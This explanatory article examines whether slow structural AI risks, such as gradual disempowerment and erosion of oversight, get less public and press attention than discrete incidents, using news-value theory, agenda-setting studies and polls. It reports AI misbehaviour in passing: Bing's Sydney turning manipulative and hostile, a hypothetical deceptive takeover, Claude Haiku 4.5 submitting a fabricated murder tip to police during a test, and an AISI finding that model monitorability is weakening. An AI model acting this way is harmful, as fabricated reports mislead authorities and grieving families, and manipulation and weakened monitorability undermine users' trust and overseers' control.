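# Public attention to slow structural risks from AI compared with discrete incidents

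## What slow risks, incidents and public attention are

Public attention to risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is the news coverage, popular concern and government effort devoted to the harms AI might do. This attention is limited, so different harms compete for it. A discrete incident is a harm or near-harm with a date, a place and an identifiable AI system, such as the crash of a self-driving car. A slow structural risk is a possible harm that builds up over months or years through many small changes in institutions, markets or habits, rather than in a single event. An example would be people gradually losing their influence over the economy as companies and governments came to need them less. Researchers disagree about whether slow structural risks get systematically less attention than discrete incidents, whether slowness is the reason, and how much the answer affects which risks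 governments regulate and spend money on addressing.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most people who wrote about AI policy sorted risks into misuse, such as someone making a fake video of a politician, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories but objected that they identify only the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. They added what they called a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's environment and incentives.

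Changing a malicious person's motives or access could prevent misuse, and a more competent or cautious engineer could prevent an accident. A risk is structural when changing any one person's behavior would leave it roughly where it was. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. On one still contested reading of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, so the trains contributed to the war even though they ran exactly as their designers intended.

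Existing incentives also shape how people build AI. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators blamed its brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash was a discrete incident, but much of its cause was structural, and commentators who blamed only the software missed that part.

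A structural risk is not necessarily slow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed example is nuclear deterrence. If AI let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, both would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The cause would be structural, but the harm would be a war that began on a particular day. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list labor displacement, which has a structural cause and develops slowly. Here, "slow structural risk" means only risks with both properties.

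The word "structural" also suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed in a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He noted that people do blame someone for an accident, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX. A slow structural risk thus tends to lack both a culprit and a date. If such risks turn out to get little coverage, either lack could explain it.

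### Catastrophes that strike and catastrophes that build up

A similar division exists among the most extreme risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writers picture such an outcome as a sudden event. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad when added together. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. The usual example is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips, which takes over factories, power grids and everything else it needs, and removes the people who might switch it off.

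Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions could weaken a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes a collapse. The damage would come from many AI systems instead of one, and would spread through particular sectors before reaching society as a whole. Kasirzadeh describes an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth, fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, distrust hinders any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

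This scenario is not purely a slow risk, because it ends in an event. Journalists in that imagined 2040 could report the blackout and, before it, every breach, fake video and round of layoffs. But the loss of resilience between these events would have no date. The public can therefore hear about an accumulative risk as a steady series of incidents, without hearing how they are connected.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track a process this diffuse, and replies that its complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. That is a reasonable research program, but it only partly answers the objection. Kasirzadeh lists the early warning signs of an approaching threshold among the open questions, and without them regulators, let alone reporters, would struggle to tell how far the process had gone.

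### How gradual disempowerment would work

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without a triggering event and, unlike the takeover scenarios that dominate discussion of AI risk, without an AI system that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the standard version of the argument.

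Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. Institutions do so partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that institutions need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payments for labor have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mostly because firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate citizens and extend rights to them. Kulveit and colleagues support this with the case of rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and can be less responsive to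 the people they govern. Culture depends on people more loosely, because ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities.

Earlier machines automated narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. In the next step, AI may replace people in nearly all cognitive work, including the work they would otherwise have moved into. Firms that leave decisions to people would then lose ground to firms that delegate them to AI, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. People lose some leverage with each function they hand over. A strike matters less when the employer can replace the strikers. A government that taxes AI profits has less to gain from a skilled and contented population, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Once AI systems produce and pass on much of the culture, an idea could spread without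 benefiting any human community.

Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems can't be relied on to keep each other in check, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state, because influence can also flow the other way through the same channels. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting policies make it richer. Fixing a problem in one system can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The problem moves from the economy to politics, where the same pressures to automate exist.

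Kulveit and colleagues leave open how bad the end state would be. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while an ever smaller part of economic and political life responds to what they want. In the absolute version, people can no longer afford basic resources such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The milder version matters for public attention because GDP would be rising, public services might be improving, and the usual figures would show no sign of trouble.

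This whole argument is conditional. Lobbying and rentier states are evidence for individual links in it, but nobody has observed the whole chain, and critics dispute several of the links, including whether people would fail to notice and correct the drift. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. If published regularly, such a figure would be an indicator, meaning a number that tracks a slow process, as the unemployment rate does. Indicators also give slow processes regular release dates, which they otherwise lack.

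Erosion of oversight is a gradual decline in people's ability to see, understand and correct what AI systems do. It is a narrower slow risk that can occur with or without the rest. For example, a benefits office might start using AI to decide claims. At first an official reads every decision. As claims pile up, officials read one in fifty, and later only those that a second AI system flags. After some years no one in the office can explain a refusal without using an AI system. Each change saves money and none is a malfunction, so oversight does not fail on any particular day.

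### Slow against sudden, present against hypothetical

Gradual disempowerment is slow, and it is also mostly a forecast. These two properties are easy to run together, because the best-known incidents are both sudden and real. But they vary independently:

| | Present | Mostly hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Job displacement | Gradual disempowerment |
| Sudden | A self-driving car crash; a chatbot that turns hostile to its users | An AI takeover |

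The Uber crash belongs in the lower left cell. So does an episode in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, became manipulative and hostile in some conversations. Users posted these conversations, and newspapers reported on them. An AI takeover, in which a system acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception, would be as sudden as a crash but has not happened.

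The slow risks are harder than the incidents to classify as present or hypothetical. Job displacement counts as present because economists can already look for it in employment figures, though they disagree about how much of any change is due to AI, and mass unemployment is still a prediction. Disempowerment is "mostly" rather than entirely hypothetical because firms already leave some decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendation to algorithms, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

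To isolate the effect of slowness on attention, a comparison has to stay within one column of the table, such as job displacement against crashes and chatbot incidents, or disempowerment against takeover. If newspapers wrote a hundred times more about car crashes than about disempowerment, the reason might be that disempowerment is slow, or that the crashes have happened. Even comparisons within a column leave other differences, such as whether there is a villain.

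### The media, public and policy agendas

Researchers who study attention usually describe it in terms of agendas. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) define an agenda in *AIDS in the 1980s* as a set of issues ranked by importance at a point in time. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, stresses that a news organization's agenda is its pattern of coverage over a week, a month or a year, which results from countless daily decisions by many journalists and their supervisors rather than from a coordinated plan.

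The media agenda consists of the issues that get news space. Researchers measure it by counting either every story on a topic in a chosen set of outlets or only the most prominent ones. The Comparative Agendas Project, a research network that sorts political activity by topic, distributes one such dataset, in which the political scientist Amber Boydstun coded every front-page story in the *New York Times* from 1996 to 2006. For AI, the convenient measure is coverage share, the proportion of a defined set of articles that mention a given risk. Coverage share depends heavily on the set chosen, so a risk that appears in a tenth of all articles about AI may still appear in almost none of the articles a typical reader sees.

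The public agenda consists of the issues people call important. The usual measure comes from the polling company Gallup, which for decades has asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in August and September 2026. Yet in a survey by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two results are compatible because AP-NORC asked for an opinion about AI, while Gallup asked people to name a problem without prompting, so AI had to compete with prices, immigration and other concerns. Only the Gallup figure measures AI's place on the public agenda, but it may understate concern about slow harms in particular, since someone who fears losing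 work to AI might well answer "jobs".

The policy agenda consists of the issues governments work on. The Comparative Agendas Project records hearings, speeches, bills, laws and court rulings in many countries and sorts them into 20 major topics and more than 200 subtopics. Scholars can then compare how much of a legislature's activity goes to transport, for example, from one decade to the next. Government spending is another measure. It is closer to what governments finally do, but it lags behind debate.

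Rogers and colleagues applied all of these measures to a single issue that grew over years. For AIDS in the United States between June 1981 and December 1988, they counted 6,694 stories in three newspapers and on three television networks, and collected 110 national polls. They measured policy by yearly federal spending on AIDS research and education, and the epidemic itself by the number of cases the Centers for Disease Control had recorded. Coverage did not follow the case count. The six outlets together ran about 14 stories a month until the middle of 1985 and about 143 a month afterwards. Between the two periods, it became known that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS, and a school dispute broke out over Ryan White, a 13-year-old in Indiana who had the disease. By then doctors had diagnosed more than 10,000 people.

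Stories about Hudson and White made up only a small part of the increase. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the two cases changed what AIDS meant to journalists, who had until then treated it mainly as a story about science and about gay men. The timing cannot prove this, since the epidemic was growing too, but cases had been climbing for four years, so their growth doesn't explain such a sudden change well. The example also makes it harder to treat slow problems and events as simple opposites, because a slow problem got sustained coverage once events had linked it to particular people.

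Agenda-setting is the influence that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people and governments treat as important. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) treats what shapes the media agenda, how that agenda affects the public, and how it affects policy as separate areas of study. The effect on the public has been studied far more than the other two. A claim that little coverage of slow risks leads to little regulation therefore needs separate evidence that news selection affects coverage and that coverage affects law.

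### Three views of the attention gap

One view is that journalists overlook slow structural risks. Journalists are more likely to report events with certain properties, called news values, and a process without a date, a victim or a culprit has few of them. People who hold this view expect the public and policymakers to neglect these risks too, so that governments end up regulating whatever caused the latest incident.

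A second view is that there is no gap in attention. Job displacement and the loss of privacy are both slow, and on this view they already get ample attention, perhaps more than the dramatic scenarios do. The third view, which concerns only gradual disempowerment, is that the hypothesis gets little attention and deserves no more, because the argument for it is weak or because nobody can yet say what to do about it.

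These positions overlap more than their defenders sometimes suggest. Someone can believe both that job displacement gets plenty of coverage and that disempowerment deserves little. People who blame news selection and people who think disempowerment is overrated agree that it gets little coverage. They disagree about whether that is a mistake, which counting articles can't settle.

Much of the rest can be tested with evidence. If slow harms in other fields, such as pollution or chronic disease, get less coverage than sudden ones of similar size, it becomes more plausible that news selection neglects slow AI risks, though a count of AI coverage might still show otherwise. If that count does show a gap, researchers would need to separate the effect of slowness from that of traits that often accompany it, such as being hypothetical, being hard to picture, and having nobody to blame. Coverage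 may also do little to move voters and legislators, in which case even a large gap would matter less than it seems. Existing laws and research budgets may favor slow risks or sudden ones for reasons unrelated to the news.

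## The case that news selection passes over slow risks

The view that journalists overlook slow structural risks rests on research into how newsrooms choose what to print. *Delving into the Discourse* (Caple and Bednarek, 2013) reviews this research and credits the American writer Walter Lippmann with first suggesting, in 1922, that certain attributes help a story get into the paper. Most work since the 1960s has instead started from *The Structure of Foreign News*, in which Galtung and Ruge (1965), two peace researchers in Oslo, asked how events in other countries become news at home. They argued that a daily newspaper is less likely to report developments that take longer than a day to unfold, even without bias or bad faith on anyone's part.

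### The twelve factors

Galtung and Ruge compare the journalist to someone turning a radio dial. Stations broadcast all the time on every wavelength, and the listener stops at signals that are strong, clear and familiar enough to make sense. From this comparison they derive eight factors that make an event more likely to become news, and they expect these to hold in any culture. They add four more that they think matter mainly in what they call the northwestern corner of the world.

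For slow risks, the most important factor is frequency, by which Galtung and Ruge mean the time an event needs to unfold and acquire meaning. The closer this time is to the interval between two issues of a newspaper, the more likely the newspaper is to report the event. A murder happens between one issue and the next, so a reporter can tell the whole story the following morning. A soldier's death in battle is just as quick, but if someone dies every minute, a daily paper will report the battle rather than the individual deaths. A country's development takes decades, so no single issue of a daily can cover all of it.

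Newspapers do cover a long process when it reaches a dramatic climax. In Galtung and Ruge's example, they ignore the years spent building a dam but report its inauguration. Many slow AI risks, including the erosion of oversight, would have no comparable event to report.

An event must also be intense enough to pass a threshold to become news. Galtung and Ruge distinguish an event's absolute size from its increase over what came before, and a slow process may be large in absolute size while increasing very little at any one time. If AI systems went from making 10% of a company's major decisions to making 60% over five years, the change would be drastic, but it would average less than one percentage point a month.

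An event is unambiguous if it has one clear meaning, or only a few, and unexpected if it is rare or nobody predicted it. Galtung and Ruge add that regular, continuing and repetitive events attract much less attention, and most slow processes fit that description on most days. This month's change looks like last month's, and people who study the process may disagree about what either change means.

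Personification is the tendency to present events as the acts of named people or small groups, where a sociologist might point to social forces. Galtung and Ruge offer five explanations for it and do not choose among them. One follows from frequency, since a person can act within a time span that suits a newspaper, whereas structures are "more difficult to pin down in time and space". Another is that one interview is enough for a story about a person, while a story about a structure takes many interviews, observation and data, and offers little to photograph.

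The remaining factors have less to do with speed. Meaningfulness covers events that are culturally close to readers or affect them, and consonance covers events that fit what people predict or want. Continuity means that a subject already in the news tends to stay there, and composition means that a minor story may run to add variety to the page. Events are also more likely to be reported if they involve powerful nations or prominent people, or if they are bad.

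Slow risks are bad news, which should help them get coverage, but they lack the first advantage Galtung and Ruge attribute to bad news, which is that it usually happens quickly. Raising a child takes years, but an accident can kill an adult in a moment, and a house burns down far faster than it goes up. Galtung and Ruge also say that when decline is the normal state, as when an important person is ill, newspapers over-report the slightest improvement relative to the steady worsening.

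### How the disadvantages add up

Galtung and Ruge suggest scoring each event 0 or 1 on each of 12 factors. Their additivity hypothesis is that a higher total makes an event more likely to become news. Their complementarity hypothesis is that a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. An event could reach a total of 6, for example, through 924 different combinations of factors. A slow process could therefore become news despite its slowness if, say, it involved a president or threatened readers directly.

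On this argument, editors pass over slow structural risks because these risks tend to lack several news factors at once. A process without a date often has no culprit either, because many people each contributed a small part. It also tends to have several plausible interpretations and rarely surprises anyone on a particular day. It therefore scores low on frequency, personification, unambiguity and unexpectedness, and would have to score high on other factors to be selected.

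These losses may also compound. Galtung and Ruge describe a chain of seven or eight steps between a foreign event and the printed page, from the reporter through the offices of a press agency to the editor and the person who lays out the page. They hypothesize that people at every step select by much the same factors. If, for illustration, a slow story had 80% of a sudden story's chance of passing each step, it would have about 21% of the sudden story's chance of passing all seven, even though no one person treated it very differently.

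Galtung and Ruge also expect journalists to accentuate whatever made a story newsworthy. If a long process gets into the paper because of its climax, the coverage will emphasize the climax over the process. They make this point about distant countries, where small changes go unreported until they produce a large one, so readers come to think that things happen there suddenly and for no reason. If the same applies to AI, a count of articles could miss part of the neglect of slow risks, because newspapers might write often about layoffs or system failures that belong to a slow process and still leave readers unaware of it.

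Galtung and Ruge limit their claim about frequency to daily papers, and they note that weekly reviews, monthlies, quarterlies and yearbooks partly correct the under-reporting of trends. A legislator's staff may read specialist reports and long magazine articles that most voters never see, so officials could know more than the public about slow risks from AI. Galtung and Ruge have a similar worry, that the papers which try hardest to resist the twelve factors probably have mostly elite readers. They want newspapers in general to print more background, mention more causes other than individual people, and train journalists to report long-term development.

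### The Norwegian test

To test the theory, Galtung and Ruge collected 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about the crises in Congo and Cuba in July 1960 and in Cyprus in March and early April 1964. The newspapers included morning and afternoon papers with different politics, so a pattern that appeared in all four was less likely to reflect one editor's taste. About 87% of the material came from four foreign press agencies, so the study is as much about international news as about Norwegian journalism.

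They coded each cutting for the people and countries it mentioned and for whether the event was positive or negative. They then looked for complementarity, expecting, for example, that ordinary people would need worse events than leaders do to get into the paper. Across nine national groups, they compared how negative the news was for top leaders, other elites and common people, and 23 of the 27 comparisons went in the expected direction. When they looked at who had caused an event, people of lower rank appeared more often in a negative context in all ten cases. They found no clear support for their prediction that news from more distant countries would be more negative.

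None of these tests involved frequency. Every cutting came from a crisis that the papers were already covering, and the coding did not record how long events took. The sample also left out the slow part of at least one crisis. Galtung and Ruge note that the Cyprus crisis took a long time to build up, but they sampled only a few weeks around the United Nations' intervention so that they could compare it with Congo. They inferred their claims about dams and trends from the comparison with radio, and they acknowledge that the article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" that the factors are at work. They called additivity almost too simple to mention and, as Caple and Bednarek point out, did not test it either.

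The results they did get have more than one possible cause. One is selection by editors. If two unrelated factors are each present in half of all events, and editors print any event that has at least one of them, then every printed event that lacks the first factor has the second, while only half of the printed events with the first factor also have the second. The factors then look like substitutes, as complementarity predicts. But the same pattern could appear in a newspaper with no selection at all, if ordinary people really experience more bad events, relative to good ones, than presidents do.

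The Swedish sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren raised this point, among other objections, in *International News* (1974), arguing that most tests of the theory were far from satisfactory because they neglected data from outside the media. Without a separate record of what happened, researchers can't tell what editors left out. His own tests used parliamentary elections, which take place whether or not a foreign paper reports them. Studies of slow risks need a separate record too. Rogers and colleagues could show that AIDS coverage lagged behind the epidemic only because federal health officials had counted the cases, and studies of disaster coverage can use death tolls in the same way. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how much influence people have lost to AI systems.

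Rosengren also thought the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove, though parts of it could be tested. This is largely because of complementarity. If a newspaper runs a long article about a trend, a defender of the theory can say that the article scored high on other factors, and with twelve factors, nearly any article will score high on some. A fair test would require scoring the stories before knowing how much coverage they got. More broadly, Rosengren objected that the theory is mostly psychological, and he wanted it set within an economic and political account of the press. Galtung replied to each criticism in the same journal.

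### What British newspapers showed

*What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) is the most direct challenge to the importance of frequency. Harcup and O'Neill looked for the twelve factors in all 1,276 page-leading news stories in the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* for March 1999. Frequency, meaning a good fit with the papers' publishing rhythm, appeared in 472 stories, or 37%. It was the third most common factor, behind unambiguity and references to elite people, but they had expected it to be higher. Unexpectedness appeared in 22% of the stories and threshold in only 14%.

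Many stories gave no clear indication of when anything had happened. Some dealt with trends, speculation or the absence of an event, and some had run in local papers weeks before. Harcup and O'Neill also noticed that people in the news business can easily supply a date. Public relations staff stage events, and journalists write about one small occurrence within a longer one. Harcup and O'Neill concluded that frequency describes how someone has constructed a story more than it describes the world, and they left it off their own list of news values. They dropped unambiguity for a similar reason, since reporters learn to write clear opening sentences about unclear matters. They also dropped personification, because most of the stories they read concerned organizations and issues rather than individuals.

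Harcup and O'Neill's replacement list has ten items: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups, and the newspaper's own agenda. A slow risk fits this list better than the twelve factors it replaces. Such a risk can be bad news of great magnitude and relevant to nearly everyone, and nothing on the list requires it to happen quickly. If Harcup and O'Neill are right, slowness makes a risk less convenient to report, but a competent reporter can still cover it.

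Harcup and O'Neill's evidence does not go quite that far, however. The stories without a clear timescale included many about celebrities, pets and television, particularly in the *Sun*, and the popularity of such items implies little about the prospects of an article on institutional change. Harcup and O'Neill read only what the papers had printed, so they could not see which trends editors had rejected or never noticed. They describe their figures as broadly indicative, because deciding whether an event is "unambiguous" takes a lot of interpretation. And picking out a small occurrence is how the dam gets into the newspaper in Galtung and Ruge's account, but the resulting article may be about a ceremony.

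A later study, *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016), applied their ten values to 711 page leads from ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news was the most common value, appearing in 62% of the stories, followed by surprise in 49%. Magnitude appeared in only 23%, which suggests that a slow risk's size alone may not get it into the paper. Harcup and O'Neill expanded the list to fifteen values, adding conflict, drama, exclusivity, strong pictures or sound, and the likelihood that people will share a story online. They did not restore frequency, but the revised list still favors fast events. It keeps surprise and adds drama, by which they mean things like searches, rescues and court cases, which mostly happen over hours or days.

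Harcup and O'Neill also looked at the 25 British news items shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. One was a *Telegraph* infographic showing the deaths over time of Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces. It was not pegged to a new development. Harcup and O'Neill take this as support for earlier research suggesting that data collected over time can become a popular item if presented visually. Coverage of slow AI risks could benefit from the same treatment, but only where somebody has been collecting the data.

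It is also unclear whether faster media give slow risks less coverage. Galtung and Ruge speculated that if newspapers came out every minute, reporters might cover the individual soldier instead of the battle. By that logic, news sites that update continuously should suit slow processes even less than daily newspapers did. Harcup and O'Neill suggest the opposite could happen in print, because papers that can no longer be first with an event may turn to background and analysis, though they may turn to entertainment instead.

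### Alarms and patrols

Coverage of a subject depends partly on what came before it, which lists of news values leave out because they treat each story separately. In *Making the News* (2013), Amber Boydstun, a political scientist who coded the front pages of the *New York Times*, theorizes that newsrooms switch between two modes. In alarm mode, reporters wait for something to happen and rush to it. In patrol mode, they stay with a subject and report whatever they find. An alarm often leads to a patrol, which lasts until the next big story draws the reporters away.

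After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, for instance, news organizations kept reporters in the area for weeks. Some of those reporters began writing about racial inequality in housing and poor administration at the federal emergency agency. Both problems had existed for years, and they received attention because the storm had brought reporters to the area.

Galtung and Ruge's continuity factor predicts much the same thing. They expect a subject that has made headlines to remain news for some time, even if the events become much smaller, partly because editors have already committed people and space to it and partly because readers now understand it. Slow risks may gain more from this than sudden ones, because a continuing process can keep supplying reporters with material, whereas an earthquake is over when they arrive. A slow risk's main difficulty may therefore be getting into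 the news at all, and a single well-placed incident could overcome that, as the cases of Rock Hudson and Ryan White may have done for AIDS.

A patrol can also come before the alarm. Reporters at the *Boston Globe* spent months investigating the sexual abuse of children by Catholic priests and the Church's concealment of it, and their 2002 articles became an alarm for the rest of the press. By Boydstun's figures, fewer than 0.5% of the alleged assaults over four decades took place in 2002, but 32% of the survivors came forward that year. The *Globe* had in effect turned decades of abuse into a news event with a date. The investigation took a team of reporters and a lot of money, and the abuse had identifiable victims and perpetrators, which erosion of oversight may not have.

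Boydstun and three coauthors later studied media storms, surges of coverage so large that even people who don't follow the news hear about the subject. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, they asked why some events set off at least a week of such coverage when very similar events do not. Their answer is that it depends on how newsworthy the event is, the political and cultural setting, the space available in the news, and the attention of people outside the news. On this account, a long-running problem can be part of the setting that makes an event resonate, but an event or disclosure still has to start the coverage.

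One proposal holds that ordinary news should work like a burglar alarm, catching the public's attention when a problem becomes acute and otherwise leaving people alone. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett objected that the news gives many false alarms, and that the proposal makes no provision for a public problem that sets off no alarm. Slow structural risks are a plausible example. If reporters usually start investigating where something has already gone wrong, a process in which nothing visibly goes wrong could continue for years close to where they are working.

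### Two stories about oversight

Two stories from late 2026 illustrate what the theory predicts for AI. Both concern whether people can keep control of what AI systems do, and both describe observations rather than forecasts.

The sudden incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic. On July 18, during a test that had it carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of this from Anthropic in October. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. In a statement, the police reminded technology companies that such cases involve grieving families.

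The slow story came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government. It concerned monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. It then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

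The table shows how an editor at a general American newspaper might score both stories on Galtung and Ruge's factors. It omits composition, which depends on the other news of the day, so the highest possible total is 11.

| Factor | False police tip | Weakening monitorability | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 | 0 | One act on one day; a trend over months |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | The tip did no serious damage; the trend has no intense moment |
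| Unambiguity | 1 | 0 | A false tip is plainly wrong; "monitorability" needs explaining |
| Meaningfulness | 1 | 1 | An American murder case; AI systems that readers may use |
| Consonance | 1 | 1 | Both fit the expectation that AI is hard to control |
| Unexpectedness | 1 | 0 | Few people imagined such a tip; AISI had predicted the trend |
| Continuity | 1 | 1 | Both followed other reports of AI systems misbehaving |
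| Elite nations | 1 | 1 | The United States; the United Kingdom |
| Elite people | 0 | 0 | Neither depends on a famous person |
| Personification | 1 | 0 | A named model did it; the trend has no single author |
| Negativity | 1 | 1 | Both are bad news |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | |

Several of these scores are debatable. Claude is not a person, but headline writers use its name as they would a person's, as in Sinkewicz's (2026) Fox Business article, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*. An editor who counted possible consequences might let the monitorability finding pass the threshold. Frequency is even harder to score. Anthropic disclosed the false tip in a report on October 9, 83 days after it happened. The AISI finding also came out in a dated document, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented it in plainer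 language the same day. If publication counts as the event, both stories score 1 on frequency, and the gap narrows to three points.

The choice of list matters even more. Both stories score on four of Harcup and O'Neill's ten values from 2001: they involve powerful organizations, are bad news, are relevant to readers, and follow up earlier stories. The false tip also scores for surprise and for entertainment, which includes human interest. The monitorability finding also scores for magnitude, because its potential impact is larger. The false tip therefore leads six to five, leaving out the newspaper's own agenda, which nobody outside the newsroom can score. Three of the four points that separate the stories in the table come from frequency, unambiguity and personification, which Harcup and O'Neill dropped.

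These totals are predictions of coverage, not evidence of it. They may also be biased by hindsight, because anyone who knows that the false tip made national news may score it generously. A test would count the articles about each story in the same general newspapers, over the same number of days after October 9 and December 2. If the twelve factors are right, the false tip should have many more articles, while the 2001 list implies a much closer result. Even a large gap would not show that speed caused it, since one story involved a murder and the other was about the properties of software.

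## The case that slow AI harms already get ample attention

People who see no attention gap can point to several AI harms that are both slow and familiar. Companies automate jobs over years, biased lending models harm applicants one at a time, surveillance spreads camera by camera, and people who ask a chatbot for advice every day may come to depend on it without noticing. By Galtung and Ruge's reasoning, daily newspapers should struggle to cover all four, yet all four come up regularly in public debate. On this view, slowness does not greatly limit the attention a harm gets, and the AI risk that gets too much attention is human extinction.

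Many critics of extinction talk also argue that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as bias and job loss. This is compatible with the claim that slow harms already get ample attention only if those harms would get even more without talk of extinction. Polls can partly test how much attention slow harms get, but finding out whether extinction talk reduces it requires an experiment or a sudden change in the news.

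### What people say when pollsters ask

Most Americans say they expect slow harms from AI when pollsters ask about them. In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs had risen seven points since 2024, and twelve points among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) asked another Pew sample about personal data, and Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025) asked about creativity and relationships.

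Questions about extinction vary much more in their wording. Examples come from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a March 2026 survey about technology in general; a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026); and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

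| Kind of harm | Poll | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the U.S. over the next 20 years? | Fewer: 71%; more: 5% |
| Slow | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Will increased use of AI make your personal information more or less secure? | Less: 71%; more: 3% |
| Slow | Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | Will AI improve or worsen people's ability to think creatively? | Worsen: 53%; improve: 16% |
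| Slow | Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | Will AI improve or worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships? | Worsen: 50%; improve: 5% |
| Slow | YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned are you about technology's effect on government surveillance? | Very or somewhat: 76% |
| Extinction | YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | Very or somewhat: 41% |
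| Extinction | Jain, May–June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Likely: 27% |
| Extinction | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat: 73% |

The extinction figures run from 27% to 73%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions. A person can be somewhat concerned about something AI could do while thinking it unlikely. The YouGov survey allows the fairest comparison because the same people used the same scale for both kinds of harm. Far more of them were concerned about surveillance than about the end of the human race, which supports the first claim, though YouGov asked about technology in general. But surveillance already exists and extinction is hypothetical, so the gap may have nothing to do with how fast each harm develops.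 None of these polls asked about a discrete incident such as a crash or a hack.

People can also expect a slow harm without feeling threatened by it. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That share is still well under half the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

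### What people name without a prompt

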